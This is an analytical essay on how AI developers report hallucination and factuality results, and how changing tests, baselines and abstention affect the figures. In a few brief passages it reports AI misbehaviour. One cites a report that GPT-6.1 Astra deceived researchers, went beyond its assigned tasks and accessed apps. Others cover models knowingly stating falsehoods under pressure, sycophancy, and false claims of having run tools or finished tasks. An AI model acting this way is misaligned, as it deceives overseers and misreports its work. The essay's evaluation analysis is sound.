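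Relative changes like these don't show how common errors are. The two GPT-5.4 figures together give some indication, because cutting false claims by a third reduces the share of flawed responses by less when many responses contain several errors. If errors were independent and the two models' answers were equally long, the figures would fit a test in which roughly 80% of GPT-5.2's responses and 65% of GPT-5.4's contained an error. Errors tend to cluster, so this is only a rough guess, but the rates were probably very high.

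### Three prompt sets, then one, then three

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts:

- Factuality-heavy prompts, the primary set, represent ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts.
- User-flagged prompts come from conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error.
- High-stakes prompts are difficult questions about medicine, law and finance.

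As with GPT-5, OpenAI uses a grader with web access and reports both claim-level and response-level error rates. It warns that it chose the prompts because they are likely to cause hallucinations, so the results "do not reflect production prevalence" (how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use).

In the card, OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 Instant improved significantly on GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, but it gives the rates only in a chart. In its announcement, OpenAI claimed 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on especially challenging user-flagged conversations, according to The Verge (2026). Neither figure is for the primary set.

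Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) kept only the user-flagged set. OpenAI still reported the share of responses with any error, but replaced the share of false claims with a measure of how often a model repeats the specific error that a user had reported. The largest model in the family, GPT-5.6 Sol, made "slightly fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.5 and repeated reported errors significantly less often.

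The new measure is useful for checking whether OpenAI has fixed known problems. It is less informative about overall accuracy, since a model could avoid the reported error and make a different one in the same answer. This may have happened with Sol, because its repeated errors fell by more than its errors overall.

On August 6, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for ChatGPT. The card for this update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), brings back all three sets and compares both models with GPT-5.5 Instant. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower on every set. Luna's were over 60% lower on high-stakes prompts but only about 30% lower on the other two sets. The launch post, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), gives figures only for financial, medical and legal prompts, where responses with an error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common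 with Luna.

OpenAI reported a slight gain for Sol in July and a 60% gain in August. The August version was a different model, tuned for everyday chats, and OpenAI had also changed the baseline. In July it compared Sol with GPT-5.5, its previous flagship, and in August with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that Sol was replacing in ChatGPT. OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 Instant at low reasoning effort, and found it weaker than the flagship on cybersecurity tests even at very high effort, so it may well be weaker on facts too. The 60% figure therefore fairly describes the change for a subscriber who had been using the Instant model, but it doesn't show that Sol was 60% more accurate than the best model OpenAI already had.

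### GPT-6 and after

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reused the user-flagged set and the two measures from July. OpenAI wrote that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings, and again showed the rates in a chart. It warned more firmly than before that error rates on these conversations "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production", and that it expects them to be much higher than the true rates.

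Astra's launch post gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which was 66% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI temporarily replaced these figures with others that put the reduction at 79%. The 4.2% rate probably comes from a different test, since it seems far too low for conversations chosen because earlier models had failed on them.

On September 22, OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the card. Both made substantially fewer factual errors on user-flagged prompts than the GPT-5.6 models of the same names. Their answers were also shorter on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, by about 45% for Sol and about 35% for Luna.

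OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length but describes no such adjustment for factual errors. If 5% of claims are false and errors are independent, cutting an answer from 20 claims to 11 lowers its chance of containing an error from 64% to 43%. Some of the improvement on user-flagged prompts could therefore come from brevity, if answers to those prompts also got shorter. The improvement on the second measure is harder to explain this way, though a shorter answer can also omit the point an earlier model got wrong.

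Two OpenAI documents from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, still list only the user-flagged set under hallucinations. OpenAI did not launch GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the release after the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

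OpenAI gave factuality its own heading in its September launch post, *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna*. The headings in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional work, computer use, code style, cybersecurity and safety, but not factuality. OpenAI put the assessments of biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities near the front of the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on November 17, 2026.

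### Fabrications under other headings

OpenAI classes some false statements as deception, so readers who look only at the hallucination section will miss them. In one test for GPT-5, OpenAI asked questions about charts but removed the images. It judged 87% of o3's responses deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. By most definitions, a model that describes a chart it never received is also hallucinating. In another test, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, and the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking.

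These gains are much larger than the one on SimpleQA, and OpenAI had trained for them directly. It trained gpt-5-thinking on impossible tasks, including some with broken tools or missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The results are good evidence that this training worked on similar tasks, but weaker evidence about ordinary factual errors, where the request contains no sign that the model lacks the answer.

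A similar test for GPT-6 gives the model a task that needs search, without a working search tool, and counts how often the model fails to mention that it couldn't search. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's at maximum reasoning effort. Those rates could be 50% and 5%, or 1% and 0.1%, and only the accompanying chart shows the actual figures.

Another measure comes closer to ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used an automatic judge to look for misbehavior. To check the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite replies in the same way and compared the results with GPT-5.5's real replies. The estimated rates of misbehavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

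The simulation predicted that Sol would conceal its uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5. It also seems to have predicted more fabricated facts, since OpenAI plays down "the increases" by saying that such fabrications are very rare and that its judge for them is imprecise. OpenAI samples these conversations at random but excludes those with images or audio and those of users who don't share their data. The same procedure, with a grader that checks facts on the web, could give a rough error rate for ChatGPT in actual use.

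### Why the reductions cannot be multiplied

OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer false claims for GPT-5.5 Instant than for GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, and then 68% fewer flawed responses for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. These reductions can't be compounded into a total of about 85%, because the first counts false claims and the second counts flawed responses.

Changes between successive models can be multiplied together when every model takes the same test and the evaluator measures the same thing each time. In the GPT-5.2 figures, the share of false claims changed by a factor of 1.5 / 1.1 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and 0.8 / 1.5 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. The product is 0.8 / 1.1, which is the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. But the two steps from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol can't be multiplied this way, because the first is measured in claims and the second in responses.

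Suppose that each answer contains ten claims, that errors are independent and that 10% of GPT-5.3 Instant's claims are false. After both steps, 1.3% of claims would be false, a reduction of 87%. The share of responses with an error would fall from 65% to 12%, a reduction of 81%. In this example the shortcut gives a figure between these two reductions, so mixing units may not distort the estimate much on its own.

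Changing the prompts between releases can cause a larger distortion when reductions are combined. For example, a model might make 20 errors on medical questions and 20 on history questions. The next release halves the medical errors, and its card covers only medicine. The one after that halves the history errors, and its card covers only history. Compounding the two reductions gives a 75% drop, but total errors have fallen from 40 to 20, a 50% drop. OpenAI creates the same problem by using high-stakes prompts in one document and user-flagged prompts in the next.

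Another difficulty is that user-flagged prompts can exaggerate progress, because OpenAI collects them from conversations in which earlier models failed. Suppose that a series of models are all equally accurate but make different mistakes. On prompts flagged by users of the first model, the first model might be wrong 60% of the time and the second 40%, a reduction of one-third. If OpenAI then collected new prompts from users of the second model, the third would show the same reduction relative to the second. Combining three such reductions would suggest that the error rate had fallen by about 70%, although no model had improved. OpenAI doesn't explain how often it refreshes the set, so it isn't clear how much this affects the reported progress.

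Successive comparisons may also use different models under the same name. Since August 2026, there have been two models called GPT-5.6 Sol, one for ChatGPT's chats and one for coding and other work. OpenAI doesn't specify which one it used when it compares Astra's factual errors with Sol's. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June. It names the June version as the baseline in its tests of disallowed content, but not in its hallucination tests.

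In the sections of its cards on disallowed content, OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare new scores with those from older cards. The same reasoning applies to hallucination rates. OpenAI could make long-term comparisons possible by rerunning its older models on one fixed set of prompts, with the same grader, at each major release. The GPT-5.2 card did this on a small scale and showed a regression from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 that comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1 alone would have hidden.

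## What Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Chinese developers have reported

Google and the main Chinese developers have relied largely on public factuality tests, while Anthropic combines public tests with its own. The companies differ more in how much detail they publish than in which tests they use. Anthropic usually reports wrong answers and abstentions separately, whereas Google and the Chinese developers have mostly reported a single score. xAI has reported error rates for answers its models produced using web search. Meta's launch results for Llama 4 included no factuality test.

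### Anthropic's early tests

In November 2023, Anthropic announced that Claude 2.1 made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0. It tested the models on a large set of difficult factual questions aimed at known weaknesses of language models, using a rubric that separated false claims from admissions of uncertainty. On a question about the fifth most populous city in Bolivia, "Montero" counted as a false claim, while "I'm not sure" did not. Anthropic wrote that Claude 2.1 was significantly more likely to decline than to give a wrong answer, so much of the reduction evidently came from abstention.

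According to the same announcement, Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than the previous version in grounding tests on long documents, and it wrongly concluded that a document supported a claim only a third to a quarter as often.

Anthropic described its tests in more detail in the Claude 3 model card of March 2024. It used three sets of questions:

- *100Q Hard* had 100 obscure questions written by people, such as why a grocery store called Berkeley Bowl has that name.
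- *Multi-factual* had questions with several parts, such as one about a historian's education and early career.
- *Easy-Medium QA* had about 60 questions with readily available answers, such as who created Esperanto.

Claude 3 Opus answered 46.5% of the 100Q Hard questions correctly, almost twice Claude 2.1's share, and gave fewer wrong answers. On the multi-factual set, its accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 43.8% for Claude 2.1, and its share of wrong answers was about half as large. Abstention alone can't explain the drop in wrong answers, because accuracy also rose.

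All the models did almost perfectly on the easy set, which Anthropic used to check that they weren't declining too many easy questions. This is a sensible control that takes little effort. If a developer trained a model to decline whenever it was slightly unsure, they would immediately see a lower score on the easy set.

The hard set has the same weakness as SimpleQA, though. Anthropic chose questions that the Claude 2 family tended to answer dubiously or incorrectly, which put Claude 2.1 at a disadvantage against any successor.

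Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, then covered alignment, reward hacking and model welfare but left out closed-book factuality tests. Factual questions were back by November, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 included a chapter on honesty, with sections on factual questions and false premises.

### The tests in Anthropic's 2026 cards

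Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 added a section on factual honesty in several languages. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, followed two months later. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to that model's card, gives some of the results from its charts. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of questions correctly and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%, leaving 27% wrong. Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly.

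The score for Opus 4.6 is surprisingly low, since Claude 3 Opus scored 46.5% two years earlier on a test with almost the same name. With about 100 questions, a difference of five or six points could be chance. But two years of progress should have produced a large gain, so Anthropic has probably replaced some questions or made the grading stricter. Outsiders can't check because Anthropic hasn't published the set.

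Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on June 9, contains the fullest set of tests. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 is available only to vetted partners. Anthropic divides hallucinations into factual ones, which are errors about the world, and situational ones, which are errors about the model's own circumstances, such as a false claim that it ran a program.

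Anthropic tested for factual hallucinations with four closed-book benchmarks: 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and ECLeKTic. It graded each response as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and calculated a net score.

### ECLeKTic and knowledge in other languages

ECLeKTic is a Google test of whether a model can use a fact in a language other than the one it probably learned it in. Google chose topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one of twelve languages, wrote a question about each, and translated it into the other eleven. For example, if a small German town has an article only in German, a model that can name the town's founder in German but not in Korean has learned the fact but can't use it in every language.

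In Google's scoring of ECLeKTic, a model succeeds only if it answers correctly in both the original language and the translation. Anthropic's net score treats ECLeKTic like any other set of short questions. This shows how often users would get false answers, but a low score could mean either that the model never learned the facts or that it knows them in one language and makes something up in another. Separate results for original and translated questions would distinguish these two failures.

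### More wrong answers than Opus 4.8

Mythos 5 had a higher net score on all four tests than Claude Opus 4.8, released two weeks earlier, but gave more wrong answers on three of them. Anthropic explained that Opus 4.8 had improved its net score mainly by abstaining when uncertain, while Mythos 5 improved by answering more questions correctly.

| | Did better in the June 2026 card |
|---|---|
| Net score, all four closed-book tests | Mythos 5 |
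| Share of wrong answers, three of the four tests | Opus 4.8 |
| Rejecting false premises about facts | Opus 4.8 |
| Solving science and mathematics problems despite a wrong suggestion | Mythos 5 |
| Not contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic called the share of wrong answers "the most direct measure of factual hallucination". Its most capable model did worse on that measure than a model it had released the month before. Anthropic disclosed this in the body of a card of more than 300 pages, but the executive summary doesn't mention factual accuracy.

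Opus 4.8 could still be the better choice where errors are especially harmful, as they might be in medicine. Calculating the penalty per error at which the two models tie requires their shares of right and wrong answers, which Anthropic shows in a chart but doesn't state in the text.

Independent results show a similar split. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 had the highest net score and the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it could have abstained.

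### False premises and missing files

Anthropic tests whether a model rejects false premises by asking about each one both directly and indirectly, much as Jung and Gonen did with invented names. The model gets credit only if it rejects the premise both times. A model that rejects 90% of the premises when asked directly and 70% when asked indirectly would score between 60% and 70%, depending on how much the failures overlap. This is stricter than averaging the two rates, which would give 80%.

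Anthropic considers a model dishonest if it rejects a premise when asked directly but goes along with it when a user takes it for granted. That may be too harsh in some cases, because a model might retrieve different information for the two questions, as people sometimes do, though the user still gets a false answer.

In a second version, the user proposes a wrong answer to a problem in mathematics or science, sometimes while pressing the model to accept it. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were nearly tied, ahead of all the Opus models. The score is the share of problems the model still answers correctly, so it depends on ability as well as resistance to pressure. For example, if two models can solve 90% and 70% of the problems, and each gives up 10% of its correct answers when the user proposes a wrong one, they will score 81% and 63% despite being equally suggestible. Part of the Mythos models'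 lead may therefore come from being better at solving these problems.

Anthropic also used two sets of 500 prompts to test situational hallucinations. In one, the user asks the model to run code or read a file without giving it the tools to do so. In the other, the prompt refers to something missing, such as an attachment. A model that invents a tool's output has hallucinated, even if its guess is right.

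Anthropic built the tool set from cases where Opus 4.6 had hallucinated, and warned that this lowers that model's score relative to others. More developers should give this warning, since many tests select questions in a similar way.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, has only one closed-book test, the public part of AA-Omniscience. Its hallucination section no longer includes 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified, ECLeKTic or the false-premise tests.

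Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale. This was slightly below Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and ahead of all other Claude models. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. This time Anthropic reported the change in the executive summary as well.

Mythos 5.1 answered more questions than Mythos 5, and about half of the additional answers were right. The net score, which is right answers minus wrong answers, hardly changed, so the additional right and wrong answers must have been about equal in number.

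A user who wants a best guess may welcome those answers, but they are slightly worse for a user who can't check them. A test that counts only accuracy would show them as an improvement, and Fable 5.1 ranked slightly above Fable 5 for accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*.

### Why 57 became 43

Anthropic's figure of 57 for Mythos 5.1 is 14 points above the 43 that Artificial Analysis listed for Fable 5.1 that month. The public part of AA-Omniscience has 600 of the 6,000 questions, so chance alone would usually move the score by no more than about six points in either direction, which is too little to explain the gap.

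The public questions may be easier, or some may have reached the training data. Artificial Analysis released them in November 2025, and Anthropic's training data for this model runs to June 2026. Grading may also differ, because Artificial Analysis has a separate grade for partly correct answers and Anthropic does not. If Anthropic's grader counts some partly correct answers as correct, the net score Anthropic reports will be higher.

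A third possible reason is that the two companies tested different configurations. Anthropic ran its factuality tests on Mythos 5.1. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, the version that most customers use, whose safeguards can send a question to a weaker model. Fable 5's classifiers look for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic's apps automatically send flagged questions to an Opus model, but the programming interface doesn't do this by default. When Anthropic audited the behavior of Fable 5.1, it sent cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and questions about biology or AI research to Opus 5. A score for Fable 5.1 with these fallbacks may therefore combine answers from three models.

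The fallbacks are unlikely to explain most of the gap. If 10% of the questions went to an Opus model with a net score 30 points lower, the total would fall by only three points. The choice of questions and the grading probably matter more, and Anthropic could settle this by also running the model on the full set.

### Honesty beyond factual questions

Both cards include MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester first finds out what the model believes, then has a user or a system prompt (instructions a business gives the model before a conversation) push it to say something else. In June, Anthropic reported the share of prompts on which the model lied (lower is better), but in September it reported the share on which the model stayed honest (higher is better).

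On the September version, with 904 prompts, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts. When a system prompt instructed it to write a conspiracy theory, for example that aliens had built the pyramids, Mythos 5.1 identified the claim as false in its reasoning but wrote it anyway, partly because it judged the request low in harm. Some of this may be harmless, since a novelist could have a good reason to request such a text. But a closed-book test would miss the problem, because the model can give the right answer when asked directly.

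Mythos 5.1 did better in Anthropic's automated audit, in which two AI investigators each worked through about 2,100 scenarios with every model and a grader rated the behavior. It misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less often than previous models, and it was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Mythos 5.1 therefore hallucinates less than Mythos 5 if hallucination means these errors, but more if it means wrong answers to factual questions.

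Anthropic also uses "hallucination" broadly in its June card for Claude Sonnet 5. In the summary, it says hallucination improved markedly over Sonnet 4.6 and treats this as part of the alignment assessment.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists its accuracy on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience as 66% at a high reasoning setting. If its net score of 48 comes from the same setting, Opus 5.5 answered about 18% of the questions incorrectly. Fable 5.1, an older and larger model, had an accuracy two points higher but answered about 22% incorrectly.

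Anthropic released its latest flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), has headings for coding, cybersecurity, science and safety, but none for factuality. The system card does have a section on honesty, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Mowshowitz, lists as part of the alignment assessment.

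### Google

Google's first Gemini report, from December 2023, measured abstention as well as accuracy. It compared Gemini Pro with and without training aimed at factuality. The training reduced the share of inaccurate answers to closed-book questions from 6.7% to 3.8%. On unanswerable questions, it raised how often the model appropriately declined to answer from 0% to 69.3%. In a third test, answers based on a supplied text became more faithful to it.

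By 2025, Google was reporting factuality in the benchmark tables for each launch, with one row for SimpleQA and one for FACTS Grounding, its own test of answers based on a document.

| Score, % | SimpleQA | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.9 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 44.3 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 54.0 | 87.8 |

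Gemini 2.0 Pro did much better than 2.0 Flash on SimpleQA but slightly worse on FACTS Grounding, so the two tests measure different things. FACTS Grounding scores also depend on the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.8% to 74.2% when Google switched to stricter judges later in the year.

For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google replaced these rows with SimpleQA Verified and the wider FACTS suite:

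| Score, % | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS suite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.9 | 50.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3 | 50.4 |

Google's launch post cited the 72.1% as evidence of great progress on factual accuracy. The gain is large, but the table doesn't separate wrong answers from declined questions, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 29.3% may reflect many of either. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4, attempted only 36% of the questions on the same test.

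Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3 Pro the same month and found an accuracy of about 53% and a net score of 13. The model therefore answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and rarely abstained when it didn't know the answer. It was more accurate than its rivals, and Google's tables showed only this accuracy. Jackson and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention and so reinforce overconfidence during the later stages of training. Gemini 3 Pro's results fit that argument well, although results from a single model can't establish what caused its behavior.

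Google reported results the same way for Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, with scores of 68.7% on SimpleQA Verified and 61.9% on the FACTS suite. Artificial Analysis found that this model had a hallucination rate of 91%, measured as a share of non-correct replies.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered only about 5% of the questions wrongly on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience. The questions have changed since 2025, but that can hardly explain a drop from 40% to 5%. Google must have made its models much more willing to abstain. Accuracy alone would hide most of this improvement. Carbon's accuracy of about 59% might even make it look barely better than Gemini 3 Pro.

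### xAI

xAI published before-and-after figures when it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. It tested the version that answers without extended reasoning, with web search switched on. One set of prompts came from real requests for information by Grok users, and the other was FActScore's, with 500 questions asking for biographies.

| Hallucination rate, % | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
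| Prompts from Grok users | 12.09 | 4.22 | 65% |
| FActScore biographies | 9.89 | 2.97 | 70% |

xAI strengthened these figures by giving absolute rates as well as a comparison, using prompts from real users, and including a public test that others can run. The reductions on the two sets are also similar, so it is less likely that either is due to chance. However, the rates can't be compared with those from SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience, which are different tests. They also don't show whether Grok 4.1's answers became shorter or contained fewer facts.

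The choice of baseline matters here too, as it did when OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 Instant. xAI's baseline, Grok 4 Fast, was cheaper than Grok 4, the company's flagship until then.

In the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI reported a dishonesty rate on MASK of 49% with reasoning and 46% without, compared with 43% for Grok 4. A measure of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, rose from 0.07 to 0.19 with reasoning and 0.23 without. So Grok 4.1 made fewer factual errors in ordinary answers than Grok 4 Fast, but was more likely than Grok 4 to say false things when a prompt pushed it to.

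In 2026, xAI's developer documentation advertised Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate on the market. This matches Artificial Analysis' April leaderboard, but the low rate mainly shows that Grok 4.20 was good at abstaining, since other models led on accuracy and net score.

### Meta

Meta reported TruthfulQA results for Llama 2 in July 2023. The largest chat model gave answers that were both true and informative to 64% of the questions, up from 50% for the same model before it was trained for conversation. Requiring answers to be informative was a good choice, since a model that refused every question would have scored zero.

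Meta's main paper on Llama 3, published in July 2024, explains how the company trained the models to decline questions they couldn't answer:

1. Take a passage from the model's training data and have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
2. Have the model answer the question several times.
3. Have Llama 3 compare the answers with the passage and judge whether they are correct and informative.
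4. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, write a refusal and train the model on that instead.

This procedure measures hallucination as a by-product, because its third step counts how often the model is confidently wrong. Meta could have published that count before and after training, but the paper's main results cover general knowledge, coding, mathematics, reasoning and similar skills. The model cards report 91.8% accuracy for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA, an older set of trivia questions. A score that high leaves little room to show improvement, and the test gives no credit for abstaining.

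Meta's launch table for Llama 4, released in April 2025, covered images, coding, reasoning, general knowledge, languages and long documents. It included MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two multiple-choice tests that require factual knowledge. These tests are weak measures of hallucination because a model that picks from listed options can't invent an answer and usually can't abstain.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba

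The main Chinese developers began using SimpleQA soon after OpenAI released it. They generally report the share of correct answers and nothing else:

| Model | Released | SimpleQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 31.0 |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu) | July 2025 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 54.3 |

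Two models with similar accuracy can give very different numbers of false answers, as GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini did in OpenAI's original results. The same could be true of models with similar scores in this table.

DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, down from 68.0% for V3, although R1 did better than V3 on the English test. It attributed the drop to safety training, which had made R1 refuse certain questions, and said that accuracy would have been above 70% without it. These refusals differ from abstentions caused by uncertainty, since R1 may well have been able to answer correctly. An ordinary grader would count both as not attempted, so a model that refuses questions on sensitive topics can appear cautious about facts.

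DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 lowered its SimpleQA score for a second time, from 30.1% to 27.8%, according to the company's comparison of the old and new versions. That August, DeepSeek reported a SimpleQA score of 93.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1, but this model could search the web. The score therefore measures how well V3.1 finds and reads sources, and it can't be compared with R1's 30.1%.

Alibaba's result stands out most. Its April 2025 version of Qwen3 scored 12.2% on SimpleQA without extended reasoning, and the July update, which is the same size, scored 54.3%. Kimi K2, which is about four times as large, scored 31.0%. Qwen3's gain is unusually large for an update, because models learn most of their facts in the first and longest stage of training. Alibaba described substantial gains in knowledge of obscure facts across many languages.

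Alibaba may have trained the update on much more factual material, some of it perhaps similar to SimpleQA's questions. The test was public by then, so the training data could also have been contaminated, though the score alone can't prove it. The Chinese SimpleQA score rose too, from 60.8% to 84.3%, a smaller gain from a higher starting point. The share of wrong answers for each version would have helped explain the increase. If the older version mostly declined to answer, for instance, the newer one could have scored higher partly by guessing more often.

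Unlike the others, Moonshot also reported grounding. Kimi K2 scored 88.5% on FACTS Grounding, and the open version of Vectara's classifier accepted 98.9% of its summaries. This leaves a hallucination rate of 1.1%, low enough that classifier mistakes could account for much of it.

### What each developer measured

The table shows the main factuality measures that each developer published for one major release. The releases are from different dates, so the table compares how developers report factuality rather than the models. A dash means that the developer's main results for that release included no such measure.

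| Developer and release | Short questions from memory | Wrong answers shown separately from abstentions | Faithfulness to supplied material | Longer answers or answers with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AA-Omniscience | Yes | Audit of invented inputs | — |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | — | — | — | Error rates on user-flagged prompts |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | SimpleQA Verified, FACTS | No | FACTS | FACTS |
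| xAI, Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | — | — | — | User prompts, FActScore |
| DeepSeek, V3.1 (August 2025) | — | No | — | SimpleQA with search |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 (July 2025) | SimpleQA | No | FACTS Grounding, Vectara's classifier | — |
| Zhipu, GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | SimpleQA | No | — | — |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 update (July 2025) | SimpleQA, Chinese SimpleQA | No | — | — |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | — | — | — | — |

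## Whether developers report selectively

Every developer has to choose which factuality results to publish. Reporting is selective, in the sense that matters here, if the choice depends on how good the results look. Outsiders can't observe this directly, because they rarely see the results that a developer leaves out. But they can look for five practices that one would expect from a company trying to flatter its models:

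- dropping a test after a poor result
- giving relative gains without the rates behind them
- comparing a new model only with the company's own older ones
- putting gains in the launch post and declines in the system card
- releasing a model without a system card

Each practice can also have an innocent explanation, such as saturated tests, better replacements, users' privacy or lack of space. A practice is evidence of selective reporting only to the extent that these explanations are implausible.

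### Tests that disappeared

OpenAI left PersonQA out of the GPT-5 system card four months after reporting that o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 on that test. It had just published PersonQA results for its gpt-oss models, so it could easily have run the test on GPT-5 too.

Anthropic and Google have made similar changes to the factuality results they report. Anthropic cut the number of closed-book tests it reports from four to one after Mythos 5 gave more wrong answers than Opus 4.8 on three of them. In its launch table for Gemini 3 Pro, Google replaced the FACTS Grounding score with the average of all four FACTS tests. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Grounding but better on the average.

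Developers also drop tests after good results, which makes these cases less suspicious than they look together. GPT-4 improved on OpenAI's adversarial questions, o1-preview on OpenAI's questions about birthdays, and GPT-5 on the LongFact and FActScore prompts. OpenAI stopped featuring these tests in later releases. If a company replaces most of its tests, some will disappear right after a bad result by chance. Selective reporting would mean that tests disappear more often after bad results than after good ones, and there are too few cases to tell whether they do.

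Some of the replacements, such as the ChatGPT prompts, were also better tests. Saturation is another good reason to change tests, and OpenAI cites it in the GPT-5.6 card for its switch to harder tests of disallowed content. But saturation can't explain why OpenAI dropped PersonQA, on which o3 still had a hallucination rate of 33%.

A developer that moves to a better test can report scores on both tests for one release, so that readers can connect the old results with the new ones. OpenAI did this for health questions in the same card. It considered the original HealthBench close to its ceiling and recommended a newer version for professionals, but published length-adjusted scores on both for GPT-5.6 and five earlier models. On the professional version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5 scored 46.2. On the original, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0, slightly below GPT-5's 57.7.

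### Relative gains and missing rivals

Users can't judge how carefully to check a model's answers from a relative reduction, such as the 33% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's later cards include charts of the rates, but several of its 2026 announcements gave only reductions. It did state the rate itself when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and that rate was low.

OpenAI reasonably worries that readers will mistake rates on difficult prompts for error rates in ordinary use, and the coverage of GPT-5.5's 86% suggests that many would. But a warning beside the number would address most of this problem. Privacy is a reason to withhold users' conversations, but not the percentages calculated from them, and xAI published such percentages for Grok 4.1.

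Developers also rarely compare their models with rivals'. Mowshowitz, writing about the GPT-5.6 card, complained that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests on their own models, which makes it hard to tell whether a score is good. Mowshowitz also worried that the user-flagged prompts were biased against GPT-5.5, and wanted older models included. The health results in the same card cover five earlier models, so lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving older models out here.

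Privacy is a better reason for leaving out other companies' models. To test Claude on ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI would probably have to send its users' conversations to a competitor. This concern doesn't apply to public tests, and OpenAI did include Claude when it introduced SimpleQA in 2024. Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but reported only accuracy, on which its own model had a large lead.

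### Launch posts, system cards and GPT-4.1

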